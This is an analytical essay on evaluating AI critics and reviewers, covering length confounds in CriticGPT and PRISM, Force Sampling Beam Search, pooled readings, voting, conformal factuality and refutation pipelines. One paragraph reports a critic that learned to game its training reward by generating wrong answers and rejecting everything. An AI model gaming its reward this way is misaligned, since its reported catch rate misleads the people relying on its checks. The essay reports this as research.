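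An experimenter can check how much the length of a critique reflects what the critic notices by planting zero, two or six errors in copies of the same program. If the critic makes more claims when there are more errors, and the extra claims name those errors, then it is writing more because it notices more. If it makes four claims every time, the length probably comes from its habits or instructions. PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to this in SWR-Bench, where the length of its reviews hardly changed with the number of known issues.

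Whether length is a confound therefore depends on the question:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Both critics as they normally write | Which critic catches more errors if I use it without changes? |
| The same claim budget | Which critic catches more if people will read only *k* claims? |
| The first *k* claims of each ranked list | Which critic is better at putting the planted errors near the top? |
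| *k* claims chosen at random | Which critic's existing claims catch more errors when order is ignored? |
| Matched critiques | Which critic catches more on the items where both wrote the same amount? |
| Regression | Which critic would catch more at length *k*, if the equation is right? |

Only the first comparison measures the total effect. The others measure different versions of the direct effect, so they can disagree even when an experimenter carries out each one correctly.

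### Why OpenAI's reviewers caught fewer bugs

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" attributes people's lower catch rate for inserted bugs, compared with the models', mainly to their shorter reviews. This might suggest that the reviewers were nearly as skilled as the models but wrote too little.

But the other two reasons McAleese and colleagues gave, gaps in domain knowledge and hard bugs, can themselves shorten a review. A reviewer who doesn't know a Python library will notice fewer problems with the code that uses it, and so write fewer comments. Some of the shortfall they attribute to length may come from these two reasons, acting along the second path of the diagram. The rest may come from reviewers who didn't report their suspicions, or who stopped looking after finding one problem.

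In one condition of the study, contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written. They often kept its comments unchanged or removed them, and less often added their own. Raters judged the resulting critiques substantially more comprehensive than those of people working alone, meaning less likely to have left out a clear and severe problem. The unaided reviews could have been less comprehensive because they were too short or because their writers knew too little about the code. The result fits both explanations equally well, because CriticGPT's comments gave the contractors both more text and more information about the code.

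Two further comparisons would help separate these explanations. Researchers could cut CriticGPT's critiques to the number of comments each reviewer wrote. If CriticGPT still caught more bugs, length alone could not explain its lead. Researchers could also ask unaided reviewers to list at least four suspicions, including ones they are unsure about. If the reviewers then caught many more bugs, they had been leaving out bugs they suspected. If they added mostly nitpicks and false claims, their short reviews probably already included the bugs they could find.

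*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* applied its search procedure to both CriticGPT and ChatGPT and chose critiques at the same four percentiles of length. CriticGPT's critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlighted passages at these settings, while ChatGPT's averaged four, five, six and seven. At the median setting, CriticGPT averaged four highlights and ChatGPT six. Comparing the two models at equal length therefore requires pairing different settings, which is possible only at four and five highlights.

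### The long reviews in PRISM

In one benchmark of scientific reviewing, the longest reviews also seem to be accurate. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated reviewers with human reviewers on 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences. A language model extracted the alleged flaws from the reviews and checked them against the paper. It discarded those it judged invalid and classified the rest as critical or minor. The reference list for each paper contains every valid flaw that any reviewer found, rather than planted flaws.

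| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| Human | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |

Reviewer2 found twice as many of the critical flaws as the human reviewers did. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues link this to its "high-volume" output. But only about 3.6% of the flaws it alleged were hallucinated, compared with about 16.2% for CycleReviewer. If Reviewer2 had just padded its reviews with guesses, we would expect a much higher hallucination rate.

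TreeReview found far fewer critical flaws than Reviewer2, even though both ran on Qwen models with 14 billion parameters and could write up to 7,000 tokens, so the token limit doesn't explain the gap between them. Reviewer2 first generates questions about a paper and then answers them, which may direct the model to more real problems. CycleReviewer had a limit of only 3,000 tokens, which may have lowered its recall.

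Reviewer2's true hallucination rate could be well above 3.6%, because the language-model judge agreed with experienced human reviewers about whether a flaw was valid in 78.2% of cases on a sample of 25 papers. The researchers also report that no reviewer hallucinated a critical flaw, but the judging prompt calls for a severity rating only if a flaw is valid, so the procedure may have produced this result.

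A reviewer that writes more also lengthens the reference list, which can lower the other reviewer's recall. Suppose a human reviewer finds 10 valid flaws and a model finds 30, with 5 in common. The list then has 35 flaws, and the human's recall is 29%. If the model had reported only 10 flaws, with 2 in common, the list would have had 18 and the human's recall would have been 56% for the same review. Planted errors avoid this problem because the list is fixed before anyone writes a review.

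In two of the paper's case studies, the human reviewers together found as many valid flaws as Reviewer2. For a paper on operations research, four human reviewers found 14 and so did Reviewer2. Half of the flaws the humans found concerned the design of the experiments. Five of those Reviewer2 found concerned the limits of the method, compared with only two of those the humans found. For a paper on training methods, three human reviewers found 11 valid flaws and so did Reviewer2, but only 2 flaws were found by both.

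These cases suggest that Reviewer2 finds problems that people had not already raised. They can't show which reviewer is better, because matching on the number of valid flaws equalizes the result that the experimenter wants to compare. A proper match would use the number of claims, including false ones, and compare Reviewer2 with one person instead of three or four.

We can still estimate how equal length would change the averages. If each flaw appears once in a review, keeping a random half of Reviewer2's claims would halve its recall of critical flaws to about 32%, close to the human reviewers' 31%. With the reference list unchanged, Reviewer2 would keep its lead at equal length only if it normally makes less than about twice as many claims as the human reviewers. That comparison matters to an author who has time for only a few comments, but halving the claims would discard half the critical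 flaws Reviewer2 finds, which an author who intends to fix every valid flaw would want to see.

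## How does Force Sampling Beam Search produce critiques of different lengths?

An experimenter can easily shorten a critique, but has to get more claims out of a brief critic to find out what it would catch with a longer list. Force Sampling Beam Search does this. Maja Trębacz, one of the CriticGPT researchers, proposed it, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* presents it as a way to balance the real and spurious problems in a critique. The search makes the critic keep writing, scores the results, and picks one critique according to how much the user values length. The user can switch between short and long critiques without retraining the critic.

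The scores come from a **reward model**, a language model trained on people's ratings to predict how highly they would rate a new text. OpenAI's contractors had ranked critiques by overall quality, and the researchers trained the reward model to predict those rankings. They used it first to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning and then to guide the search.

### One search, step by step

Each passage of code that CriticGPT quotes is called a highlight, and three backticks mark where it starts. If the researchers add three backticks to the end of an unfinished critique, the model will normally continue with another quotation and another complaint. The search uses this trick repeatedly:

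1. Start a critique with three backticks and sample four continuations, each of which runs to the end of a critique.
2. Score all four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the marker that ends each of these two critiques, and also the last paragraph if it has no highlight. Add three backticks and sample four continuations of each, which makes eight new critiques.
4. Keep the best two of the eight and extend them in the same way, until there have been four rounds.

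The first round produces four critiques and the other three produce eight each, for a total of 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28. All 28 remain available for the final choice, including those the search did not extend.

Step 3 removes closing remarks. CriticGPT's critique of the `/safedir` function ended with a statement that the issues must be addressed, and a new complaint would make little sense after that.

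Like ordinary beam search, Force Sampling Beam Search keeps a few of the best partial texts at each step, but it ranks them with the reward model, whereas ordinary beam search usually ranks them by their probability under the language model.

A critique from the fourth round has at least four highlights, and can have more because the model may add some on its own before it stops. This must have happened often, since ChatGPT's longest critiques averaged seven highlights after four rounds.

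The 28 critiques are far from independent. Every critique built from a survivor keeps the survivor's highlights and any false claims in them, and both survivors of a round may come from the same earlier critique. The search cannot delete a bad highlight, so it can only avoid one by selecting a critique that never contained it.

Forcing the critic to add highlights is also risky when there is little to criticise. The `n_lists` function with the planted error is two lines long. Once the critic has pointed out that every entry is the same list, little is left to criticise except the function's name, so three more highlights would probably be nitpicks or false claims. The reward model should give such a critique a lower score, and the final step determines how much lower is acceptable.

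### Choosing a critique with a length bonus

Out of the 28 candidates, the search returns the one with the highest value of:

`reward score + length modifier × number of highlights`

The length modifier is the drop in reward score that the user will accept for one more highlight. Suppose the best candidates with two, three, four and five highlights have reward scores of 1.8, 1.6, 1.3 and 0.7. Their totals at four settings of the modifier are as follows, with the winner in bold:

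| Highlights | Modifier 0 | Modifier 0.25 | Modifier 0.4 | Modifier 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **1.80** | 2.30 | 2.60 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 1.60 | **2.35** | 2.80 | 3.70 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 2.30 | **2.90** | 4.10 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.95 | 2.70 | **4.20** |

The third highlight lowers the reward score by 0.2, the fourth by 0.3 and the fifth by 0.6. A modifier between 0.2 and 0.3 therefore selects three highlights, a modifier between 0.3 and 0.6 selects four, and a modifier above 0.6 selects five.

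The earlier rounds rank critiques by reward score alone, so the modifier affects only this last choice, and the same search can be reused for every modifier value. With the same candidates, raising the modifier never leads to a shorter critique, because it adds more to the totals of long critiques than to those of short ones.

Reward scores have no natural unit, so a modifier of 0.4 would mean something different with another reward model. McAleese and colleagues therefore describe their four settings by the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the critique lengths found in the search. These settings averaged two to five highlights for CriticGPT and four to seven for ChatGPT.

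Those are averages, and the number still varies from program to program. If a program has several convincing problems, extra highlights lower the reward only slightly, so the search returns a long critique. If it has only one, they lower the reward more, and the search tends to return a short critique. A claim budget sets the same limit for both kinds of program, which can hide a critic's ability to notice more problems, whereas the length bonus lets some of that ability show.

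The bonus rewards highlights whether or not they are true. It also doesn't distinguish highlights from claims, so a critique that spreads one complaint over two highlights gets the bonus twice, unless the reward model lowers its score for repetition.

### Candidates that no modifier can select

If the critique with three highlights scored 1.5 instead of 1.6, no modifier would select it. A user might still reasonably want it, because it would have a better score than the critique with four highlights and more highlights than the critique with two.

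To see why, call the modifier *m* and compare the middle critique with the average of its two neighbours:

```
three highlights:       1.5 + 3m
average of neighbours:  (1.8 + 2m + 1.3 + 4m) / 2 = 1.55 + 3m
```

The search never selects the critique with three highlights. Its score is 0.05 below the average whatever the modifier *m* is, and at least one of the other two critiques must score at or above the average. The critique with two highlights wins when *m* is below 0.25, and the one with four wins when *m* is above 0.25.

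On a graph of reward score against number of highlights, the middle critique lies below the straight line joining its neighbours. The same argument applies to any candidate below such a line, with a weighted average if the neighbours are unequally far away. A candidate can be selected only if the reward score falls less per extra highlight on the way to it than on the way to the next candidate. In the original example, the drops per highlight rose from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.6. With the lower score they become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, so the middle critique fails this condition.

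This probably matters little for averages over many programs. The jump from two to four highlights happens at different modifiers for different programs, so average length still changes gradually. Someone who needs exactly three highlights on one program can ignore the bonus and take the best-scoring candidate with three.

### Separating the search from the training

McAleese and colleagues plotted the results on Human Detected Bugs, the collection of ChatGPT's own mistakes. One axis shows comprehensiveness, and the other shows how well a critique avoids hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. Both come from comparisons between critiques of the same code, which the researchers converted to Elo scores, a rating system from chess. The chance that critic A beats critic B is:

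`1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))`

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. As the length modifier rose, CriticGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but also contained more spurious claims. The four settings trace a frontier between comprehensiveness and spurious claims, but we can't convert it into a curve of catch rate against false claims per program.

The study tested both models with and without the search, which helps to separate the effect of the search from that of CriticGPT's training:

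| | Without the search | With the search |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More spurious claims than CriticGPT | More comprehensive, but still not very precise |
| CriticGPT | More precise, but sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT | More comprehensive, with a choice of settings along the frontier |

For ChatGPT, the search used the reward model that the researchers had trained on critiques. Since the selection method was the same for both models, the remaining difference must come mainly from what they wrote. The search could choose only from the candidates it had, and few of ChatGPT's were both short and accurate. Even at its shortest setting, ChatGPT averaged as many highlights as CriticGPT did at its default.

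The default CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, but only CriticGPT used Force Sampling Beam Search, so the search may account for part of its lead. Even without the search, CriticGPT missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT without the search, although they call this a naive extrapolation.

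CriticGPT without the search did less well on natural bugs. According to an appendix, one reason, besides its caution and its training with less computing power, is that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Caution alone would lead a critic to drop doubtful claims of every kind, but this critic had also learned which kinds of error contractors tend to insert.

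The search generally improved the catch rate on inserted bugs and comprehensiveness on natural ones. Forcing more highlights may have brought back some complaints that training had suppressed.

CriticGPT without the search also beat a less-trained ChatGPT on both precision and recall. McAleese and colleagues had helped ChatGPT's recall by choosing the version that caught the most inserted bugs in validation tests.

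### People editing CriticGPT's critiques

The contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better tradeoff between comprehensiveness and spurious claims than the models did alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, but they contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. This fits with the contractors deleting comments more often than they added them. A person can delete one bad comment and keep the rest, which the search can't do.

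The contractors' edits did not clearly improve the critiques overall. On natural bugs, raters preferred the edited critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time (69% confidence interval 58.0–62.8%), and they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to those of unaided people 62.8% of the time (60.5–65.1%). The intervals overlap even at this low confidence level, so the small difference could easily be chance. But if raters had cared a great deal about the false claims that the contractors removed, we would expect the edited critiques to have done better than CriticGPT's.

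Getting beyond the frontier also requires a person's time to edit each critique, which the chart doesn't show. People still miss some false claims. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a model's hallucinations.

### What the reward model prefers

The reward model that ranks the candidates limits how well the search can work. OpenAI told its raters to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. The reward model learned from their overall rankings, so it probably favours brevity to some extent, which would affect the search even when the length modifier is zero.

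The reward model may also have learned to score short critiques higher, partly because contractors typically rated their own bug descriptions higher during training than independent raters did. These descriptions were much shorter than the models' critiques. Such a bias would also help to explain why CriticGPT wrote so cautiously without the search, but the study doesn't test for it.

The researchers did find some evidence that reward scores are related to real problems. They took ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, mostly on tasks other than coding, and had CriticGPT review them without the search. When a critique alleged a problem, a contractor read it and reviewed the answer again. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Prioritizing answers whose critiques had high reward scores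 made the contractor more likely to find a problem and reduced the rate of hallucinations.

For comparison, a second rater without a critique gave supposedly flawless answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The gap between 24% and 6% somewhat overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had alleged a problem. The other 76% of those cases show how often a critique can point a reader to a problem that is minor or doesn't exist.

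The reward model seems to need planted bugs in its training data. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on ratings of unmodified code, the critics did much worse in automatic tests on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that raters disagreed too much without a known bug to refer to, which made the reward model worse. Using the search in another field would probably require planting errors there first.

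CriticGPT's training and the search also used the same reward model. If that model scores a certain kind of plausible but false complaint too highly, training encourages the critic to write such complaints and the search then selects them. McAleese and colleagues concede that even with their method, the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs remained quite high.

Rating critiques on whether they contain at least one false claim, rather than on how many they contain, may also make long critiques look better on the chart than they are. Suppose each highlight has a one in five chance of being false, independently of the others. Each added highlight then raises the average number of false claims by 0.2. But the share of critiques with at least one false claim rises from 36% to 49% between two and three highlights, and only from 59% to 67% between four and five. The fifth highlight adds as many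 false claims on average as the third, but it raises this share by about a third less.

All these results come from GPT-4-era models reviewing short code snippets without access to the rest of a project. The search would work with any critic that writes in a fixed format and has a reward model to rank its critiques. But the frontier is specific to those critics and tasks, so we shouldn't expect a current code reviewer to show the same trade-off.

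### Adjustable critics after CriticGPT

OpenAI's later code reviewer uses written instructions to set the balance between precision and recall. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) plots the reviewer's precision and recall under instructions that range from reporting only certain, critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. The critic receives the instruction before it writes, so the instruction can affect which claims it makes, whereas CriticGPT's length modifier took effect only after the search had produced all the candidates.

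The newer GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the full code repository and special supporting software, had better precision and recall than GPT-5. More information about the code and better training can therefore reduce false alarms without reducing the number of errors caught, which changing a fixed critic's length setting cannot do.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a single adjustable critic could fail at both automatic checking during a model's training and reviewing code for programmers, so they treat the human-facing reviewer as a separate training task. They accept over-sensitive checks during training, where catching mistakes matters more than avoiding false alarms. When the critic reviews code for programmers, avoiding false alarms matters more, and the critic also has to guess what the code's author intended.

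Other researchers build the trade-off into the training reward. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge whether answers to mathematics problems were right. In the standard version, the model earned a reward of 0.7 for any correct verdict. In one variation, it earned 0.8 for rejecting a wrong answer and 0.6 for accepting a right one, and another variation swapped these rewards.

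These rewards should make an unsure model more likely to reject an answer. If the model assigns probability *w* to the answer being wrong, its expected reward is 0.8*w* for rejecting it and 0.6(1 − *w*) for accepting it. Rejecting has the higher expected reward when *w* is above 43%, compared with 50% under equal rewards. Swapping the rewards raises the threshold to 57%.

As this calculation would suggest, extra reward for rejecting wrong answers raised precision and lowered recall in the experiments, while extra reward for accepting right answers did the reverse. The researchers appear to define precision and recall in terms of finding right answers rather than errors. The model with extra reward for rejections should therefore catch more wrong answers but also raise more false alarms.

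Each critique in this study ends in a single verdict, so the model can't catch more errors by listing more claims. The experiment therefore changes how cautious the critic is without changing the number of claims it gets credit for. But every new setting requires another training run, while the length modifier works on an already trained critic. The reward also depends only on the verdict, so a critique with faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one if its verdict is right.

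Rewards can push a critic to an extreme as well. When the researchers trained the model only on critiques but let it supply the answers it judged, it appeared to learn to give wrong answers, which are easy to produce, and then label every answer wrong. Such a critic has a catch rate of 100% even though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Critique-RL* (2025) describes the opposite failure. In preliminary experiments on school mathematics problems, it rewarded a critic according to another model's answers before and after that model read the critique. The critic became too conservative and encouraged the other model to leave its answers unchanged. The choice of reward had unintentionally shifted the critic's operating point.

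A more explicit way to set the balance is the *F*-beta score, a weighted version of F1. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses it as a reward for models that write answers, not critiques:

`F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)`

Values of *β* above 1 give more weight to recall, and values below 1 give more weight to precision. Suppose one critique has a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%, and a second has the reverse. With *β* = 1, both score 0.53. With *β* = 2, the first scores 0.44 and the second 0.67. With *β* = 0.5, the scores swap.

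This reward would be usable for critics if errors were planted, with the catch rate as recall, and if someone could judge which of the critic's other claims were true. A false highlight would then lower the critic's reward, whereas in Force Sampling Beam Search it earns the same length bonus as a real catch.

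## What other methods give a whole curve, and how are two curves compared?

Force Sampling Beam Search needs a reward model to rank its candidates. Without one, an experimenter can still trace a curve by having the critic read the work several times, or by filtering the claims it has already made. Both methods have an adjustable setting, and each value of that setting gives one operating point.

### Pooling repeated readings

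A critic can read the same work several times, and the experimenter can count an error as caught if the critic flags it in any reading. With more readings, the critic catches more errors and also raises more false alarms.

Dong, an independent researcher, measured both effects on short Python functions in a preregistered study. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 programming problems. Each problem had some tests visible to the model and a larger hidden set. Programs that passed the visible tests counted as correct if they also passed the hidden ones and defective if they failed them. Dong used all 110 defective programs and a random 150 of the 910 correct ones.

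The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, received the task description, the visible tests and the program. It labeled each finding as blocking or advisory, and one blocking finding was enough to flag a program. Recall here is the share of defective programs flagged, even if the finding misdescribed the defect.

A single reading by Terra flagged 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Eight readings together flagged 30.0% of them (95% confidence interval 20.0 to 40.7) and 16.0% of the correct programs (10.1 to 22.3). At every total from two to eight readings, Terra had gained between 1.63 and 1.68 percentage points of recall over a single reading for each percentage point added to the false-flag rate. This implies that a single reading flagged about 4.5% of correct programs, and that later readings added about as much recall relative to false flags as earlier ones.

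Dong's curve was still rising after eight readings. The eighth reading added 1.9 points of recall, and Dong had decided in advance to call the curve flat only if the last reading added less than 1 point. The gain comes from the 17 defective programs, out of 110, that only one reading flagged. Removing a reading at random would lose each of these with probability 1/8, for an average loss of 17/8 programs, or 1.9% of 110.

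Dong then pooled Terra's eight readings with eight by Claude Haiku 4.5 and four by GPT-6 Astra. The twenty readings flagged 48.2% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. The twelve extra readings flagged 20 of the 77 defective programs that Terra had missed (26%) and 30 of the 126 correct programs that it had not flagged (24%), which is little better than flagging a quarter of the remaining programs at random.

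The twenty readings were also not fully independent. Dong's system ran Haiku at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same output every time. Haiku's recall rose by only 1.8 points between its first and eighth readings, while Terra's rose by 19.3.

None of the twenty readings flagged any of the other 57 defective programs. Two language models judged that for 44 of these, the task description did not determine which output the hidden tests expected. This analysis was post hoc, and one of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the studies. If the raters are right, even an excellent critic would fall well short of 100% recall on these programs.

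### Keeping only claims that recur

An experimenter can also use repeated readings to remove claims, by keeping only those that appear in at least *m* of them. Suppose each of five independent readings has a 30% chance of naming a certain planted error and a 5% chance of making a certain false claim:

| Claims kept | Chance of keeping the true claim | Chance of keeping the false claim |
|---|---|---|
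| All claims from one reading | 30% | 5% |
| Made in at least 1 of 5 readings | 83% | 23% |
| Made in at least 2 of 5 readings | 47% | 2% |
| Made in at least 3 of 5 readings | 16% | 0.1% |

Requiring a claim to appear in at least two of five readings beats a single reading on both measures, so voting can improve a critic as well as move it along its curve. The improvement depends on false claims recurring less often than true ones. If the critic misreads a line the same way 80% of the time, the resulting false claim has a 94% chance of appearing in at least three of five readings.

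*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate a whole voting curve. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from clinical guidelines. The researchers selected the passages in four ways and ran the check three times with each. They then audited the flagged claims, and a clinical expert confirmed 59 as errors. Grouping the flagged claims by how many of the four selection methods led to a flag gives:

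| Methods that led to a flag | Claims kept | Confirmed errors | Precision | Share of the 59 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 160 | 59 | 37% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 110 | 46 | 42% | 78% |
| At least 3 | 75 | 38 | 51% | 64% |
| All 4 | 55 | 31 | 56% | 53% |

The 100% is guaranteed, because the list of errors includes only those that some run flagged. The expert also checked 100 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. The results imply that it accepted about 450 incorrect claims over the whole experiment (95% interval 95 to 963). It correctly flagged 284, so its true recall is probably much lower than the table suggests. Both counts include repeats.

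The same problem affects the study's figures for pooling. A single run caught 36–41% of the 59 errors, and three runs with the same selection method together caught 71–80%. That is about what independent runs would achieve, but the 59 exclude errors that every run missed, and including those would have made the runs look less independent.

Agreement between methods did not remove most of the false alarms. Even among claims flagged with all four methods, 44% were not confirmed errors, and 18 of those 55 claims were consistent with the guidelines. All four methods used the same answers and the same checking model, so a misunderstanding could easily recur from one method to the next.

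Voting can also discard nearly everything a critic finds. If Zeng and colleagues had kept only the issues that one model reported in all five runs on SWR-Bench, the catch rate would have been below 3%.

Some studies have models vote on whether work is correct, which reverses the effect of requiring agreement. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three inexpensive models judged 1,000 proofs. Requiring all three to accept a proof, instead of a majority, raised precision for correct proofs from 74% to 86% and lowered recall from 91% to 78%. Under the unanimous rule, a single objection is enough to reject a proof, so for finding errors the rule is a form of pooling.

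The best level of agreement can depend on the task. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) raised the share of models that had to agree from 30% to 80%. This generally improved results when the models checked whether a patch had fixed a vulnerability, but slightly lowered accuracy when they looked for vulnerabilities. The researchers chose 60% for all later tests.

### Changing which findings count

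If a critic grades its findings by severity, the experimenter can move it along its curve without running it again, simply by changing which grades count. Dong compared Terra with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Haiku from the same company. Both read every program eight times:

| Auditor and rule | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Terra, blocking findings only | 30.0% | 16.0% |
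| Terra, any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Sonnet, blocking findings only | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Sonnet, any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Sonnet trailed Terra by 26.4 points when only blocking findings counted and led by 24.6 when any finding counted. Dong preregistered the first comparison but made the second by regrading saved findings later, so it was exploratory. Sonnet objected to many programs but rarely rated its objections as blocking, so the severity rule affected its results much more than Terra's.

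Dong's system ran Sonnet at temperature 0, like Haiku, but sent no temperature setting to Terra, whose answers varied more. Under the blocking rule, seven more readings raised Terra's recall by 19.3 points and Sonnet's by 3.0. After a single reading, their recall had differed by only 10.1 points. Dong did not test the two models at the same temperature, so we can't tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the models and how much from the temperature.

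Adding a rule that told Terra to look for what the visible tests don't cover had a much larger effect than changing its severity rule. With the added rule, eight readings, and only blocking findings counted, Terra flagged 60.9% of the defective programs and 36.7% of the correct ones. The twenty pooled readings had almost the same rate of false flags, but their recall was 13 points lower. Dong preregistered the comparison between the two sets of instructions, but not the one with the pooled readings.

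### Dropping claims the critic is unsure of

Severity grades give only a few operating points. A critic that attaches a confidence score to each claim can give many more, because the experimenter can delete every claim below a threshold and gradually move the threshold. The scores need not be accurate probabilities. If a critic writes 90% for claims that are right half the time, the curve is the same as long as its true claims score higher than its false ones.

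Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, compared two ways to score the claims in GPT-4's answers. The first was to ask GPT-4 for its confidence in each claim. The second was to sample five new answers and count how many repeated the claim, which is a form of voting. This count can only range from zero to five, so Mohri and Hashimoto used the stated confidence to break ties.

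Recurrence looked especially promising in their experiments, but it may not measure confidence well everywhere. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of language-model agents, calls agreement between runs an unreliable signal. It cites an audit that found agreement least informative for overconfident frontier models.

### Conformal factuality

A threshold chosen by eye comes with no promise about new work. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. They developed it for answers to questions, but it would work in the same way for critiques:

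1. Collect *n* critiques, score every claim, and have people label each claim true or false.
2. For each critique, find its lowest safe threshold, above which no false claim survives. This lies just above the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
3. Choose *α*, the acceptable chance that a filtered critique still contains a false claim.
4. Sort the *n* safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
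5. Delete every claim in a new critique that scores below this threshold.

With 50 labelled critiques and *α* = 0.2, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, so the experimenter uses the 41st threshold. The new critique also has a safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new critique resembles the old ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions. In 41 of them, it is no higher than the chosen threshold, so the filtered critique has at least a 41/51 (80.4%) chance of containing no false claims.

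The argument assumes **exchangeability**, meaning that any ordering of the 51 critiques is equally likely. A team that labelled critiques of one project and then applied the threshold to another would lose the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labelled examples. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the actual share of fully factual answers varied between sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

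They labelled 50 answers by hand in each of three fields. For biographies, filtering raised the share of fully factual answers from about 25% to 80% and removed about half of the claims. For mathematics problems, it raised the share by about 15 points and removed only about 10% of the claims.

Deleting every claim satisfies any factuality guarantee, and Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that their threshold can be high enough to do this. Their curves show factuality against the share of claims removed. An experimenter who has planted errors should also plot the catch rate, because the threshold might remove nitpicks or the only claim that identifies a planted error.

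Like OpenAI's "fake problem" rating, the guarantee favours short critiques, because one false claim is enough to fail a list of any length. Mohri and Hashimoto offer a variant that guarantees a minimum share of true claims, which is closer to per-claim precision. They saw little gain from it in their experiments, but it would be more suitable for critics that write long lists.

Deleting a claim can also leave a later one without support. For example, the comment "the same mistake affects the second loop" makes no sense once the comment about the first loop is gone. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this in chains of reasoning by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

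### Trying to refute each claim

Another approach adds a second stage in which other models try to disprove the critic's claims. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, used several such stages while looking for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard over 31 days:

- **Stage A:** One agent argues that a suspected flaw is real and two try to refute it. The two refuters see only the claim, so that the first agent's reasoning does not influence them.
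- **Stage B:** Two agents argue for the claim and three against it, with different amounts of background information.
- **Stage C:** An agent tests the claim by running code where possible.
- **Stage D:** A model from a different family reviews what is left.

The stages rejected about 135 of some 171 suspected security flaws, or 79%. For the two targets where Agarwal applied the final version of the method most consistently, they rejected 25 of 30, or 83%. Stage A rejected about 63% of the claims it received, and Stage B about 42% of those that remained. Those two rates account for nearly all of the 79%, even though Agarwal credits Stage D with about five rejections. The rates for individual stages are rough because Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages afterwards and combined campaigns that had not all followed the same procedure.

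A high rejection rate doesn't show that a filter is accurate, since a filter that rejected every claim would have a rate of 100%. Agarwal did not measure how many real flaws the stages rejected, or test the method with individual stages removed. The surviving claims include some clear successes, such as four flaws with official vulnerability identifiers.

The filter also accepted a false flaw and rejected a real one. In an early campaign on the encryption library OpenSSL, ten reviewers all confirmed a reported flaw that would have helped attackers decrypt messages. An agent then compiled the library and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw did not exist, so Agarwal made testing mandatory. In the colour-management library lcms2, the reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file. Agarwal intervened, and an agent with different instructions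 found a 4.8 KB file that triggered it.

Agarwal's results give only one operating point. To get a curve, an experimenter could record how many refuters reject each claim and vary the number of rejections needed to delete it. By planting errors, the experimenter could then measure how many real flaws are lost at each setting.

### Reading two curves together

To compare two critics, an experimenter can plot catch rate against false claims per item and draw a curve for each critic on the same axes. Dong's study uses the share of correct programs flagged instead, which works if both critics use the same measure. There are three common patterns:

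- If one curve is higher throughout the range they share, that critic catches more errors at every false-claim rate tested.
- If the curves cross, one critic is better at low rates of false claims and the other at high rates.
- If the curves cover different ranges, the data don't show which critic is better at the same rate.

Sonnet and Terra are close to the third case. None of the severity rules that Dong tried gave Sonnet a false-flag rate between 3.3% and 34.0%, but Terra's rates were 16.0% and 19.3%. An experimenter could get a rate in Sonnet's gap by randomly choosing, for each program, whether to count only Sonnet's blocking findings or all of them. On average, the results would fall on the straight line between Sonnet's two points. At a false-flag rate of 16.0%, this mixture would flag about 27% of the defective programs, compared with Terra's 30.0%. Dong mentions such mixtures but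 did not test one, and the 3-point difference is weak evidence that Terra is better, because the interval for Terra's recall alone spans 20 points.

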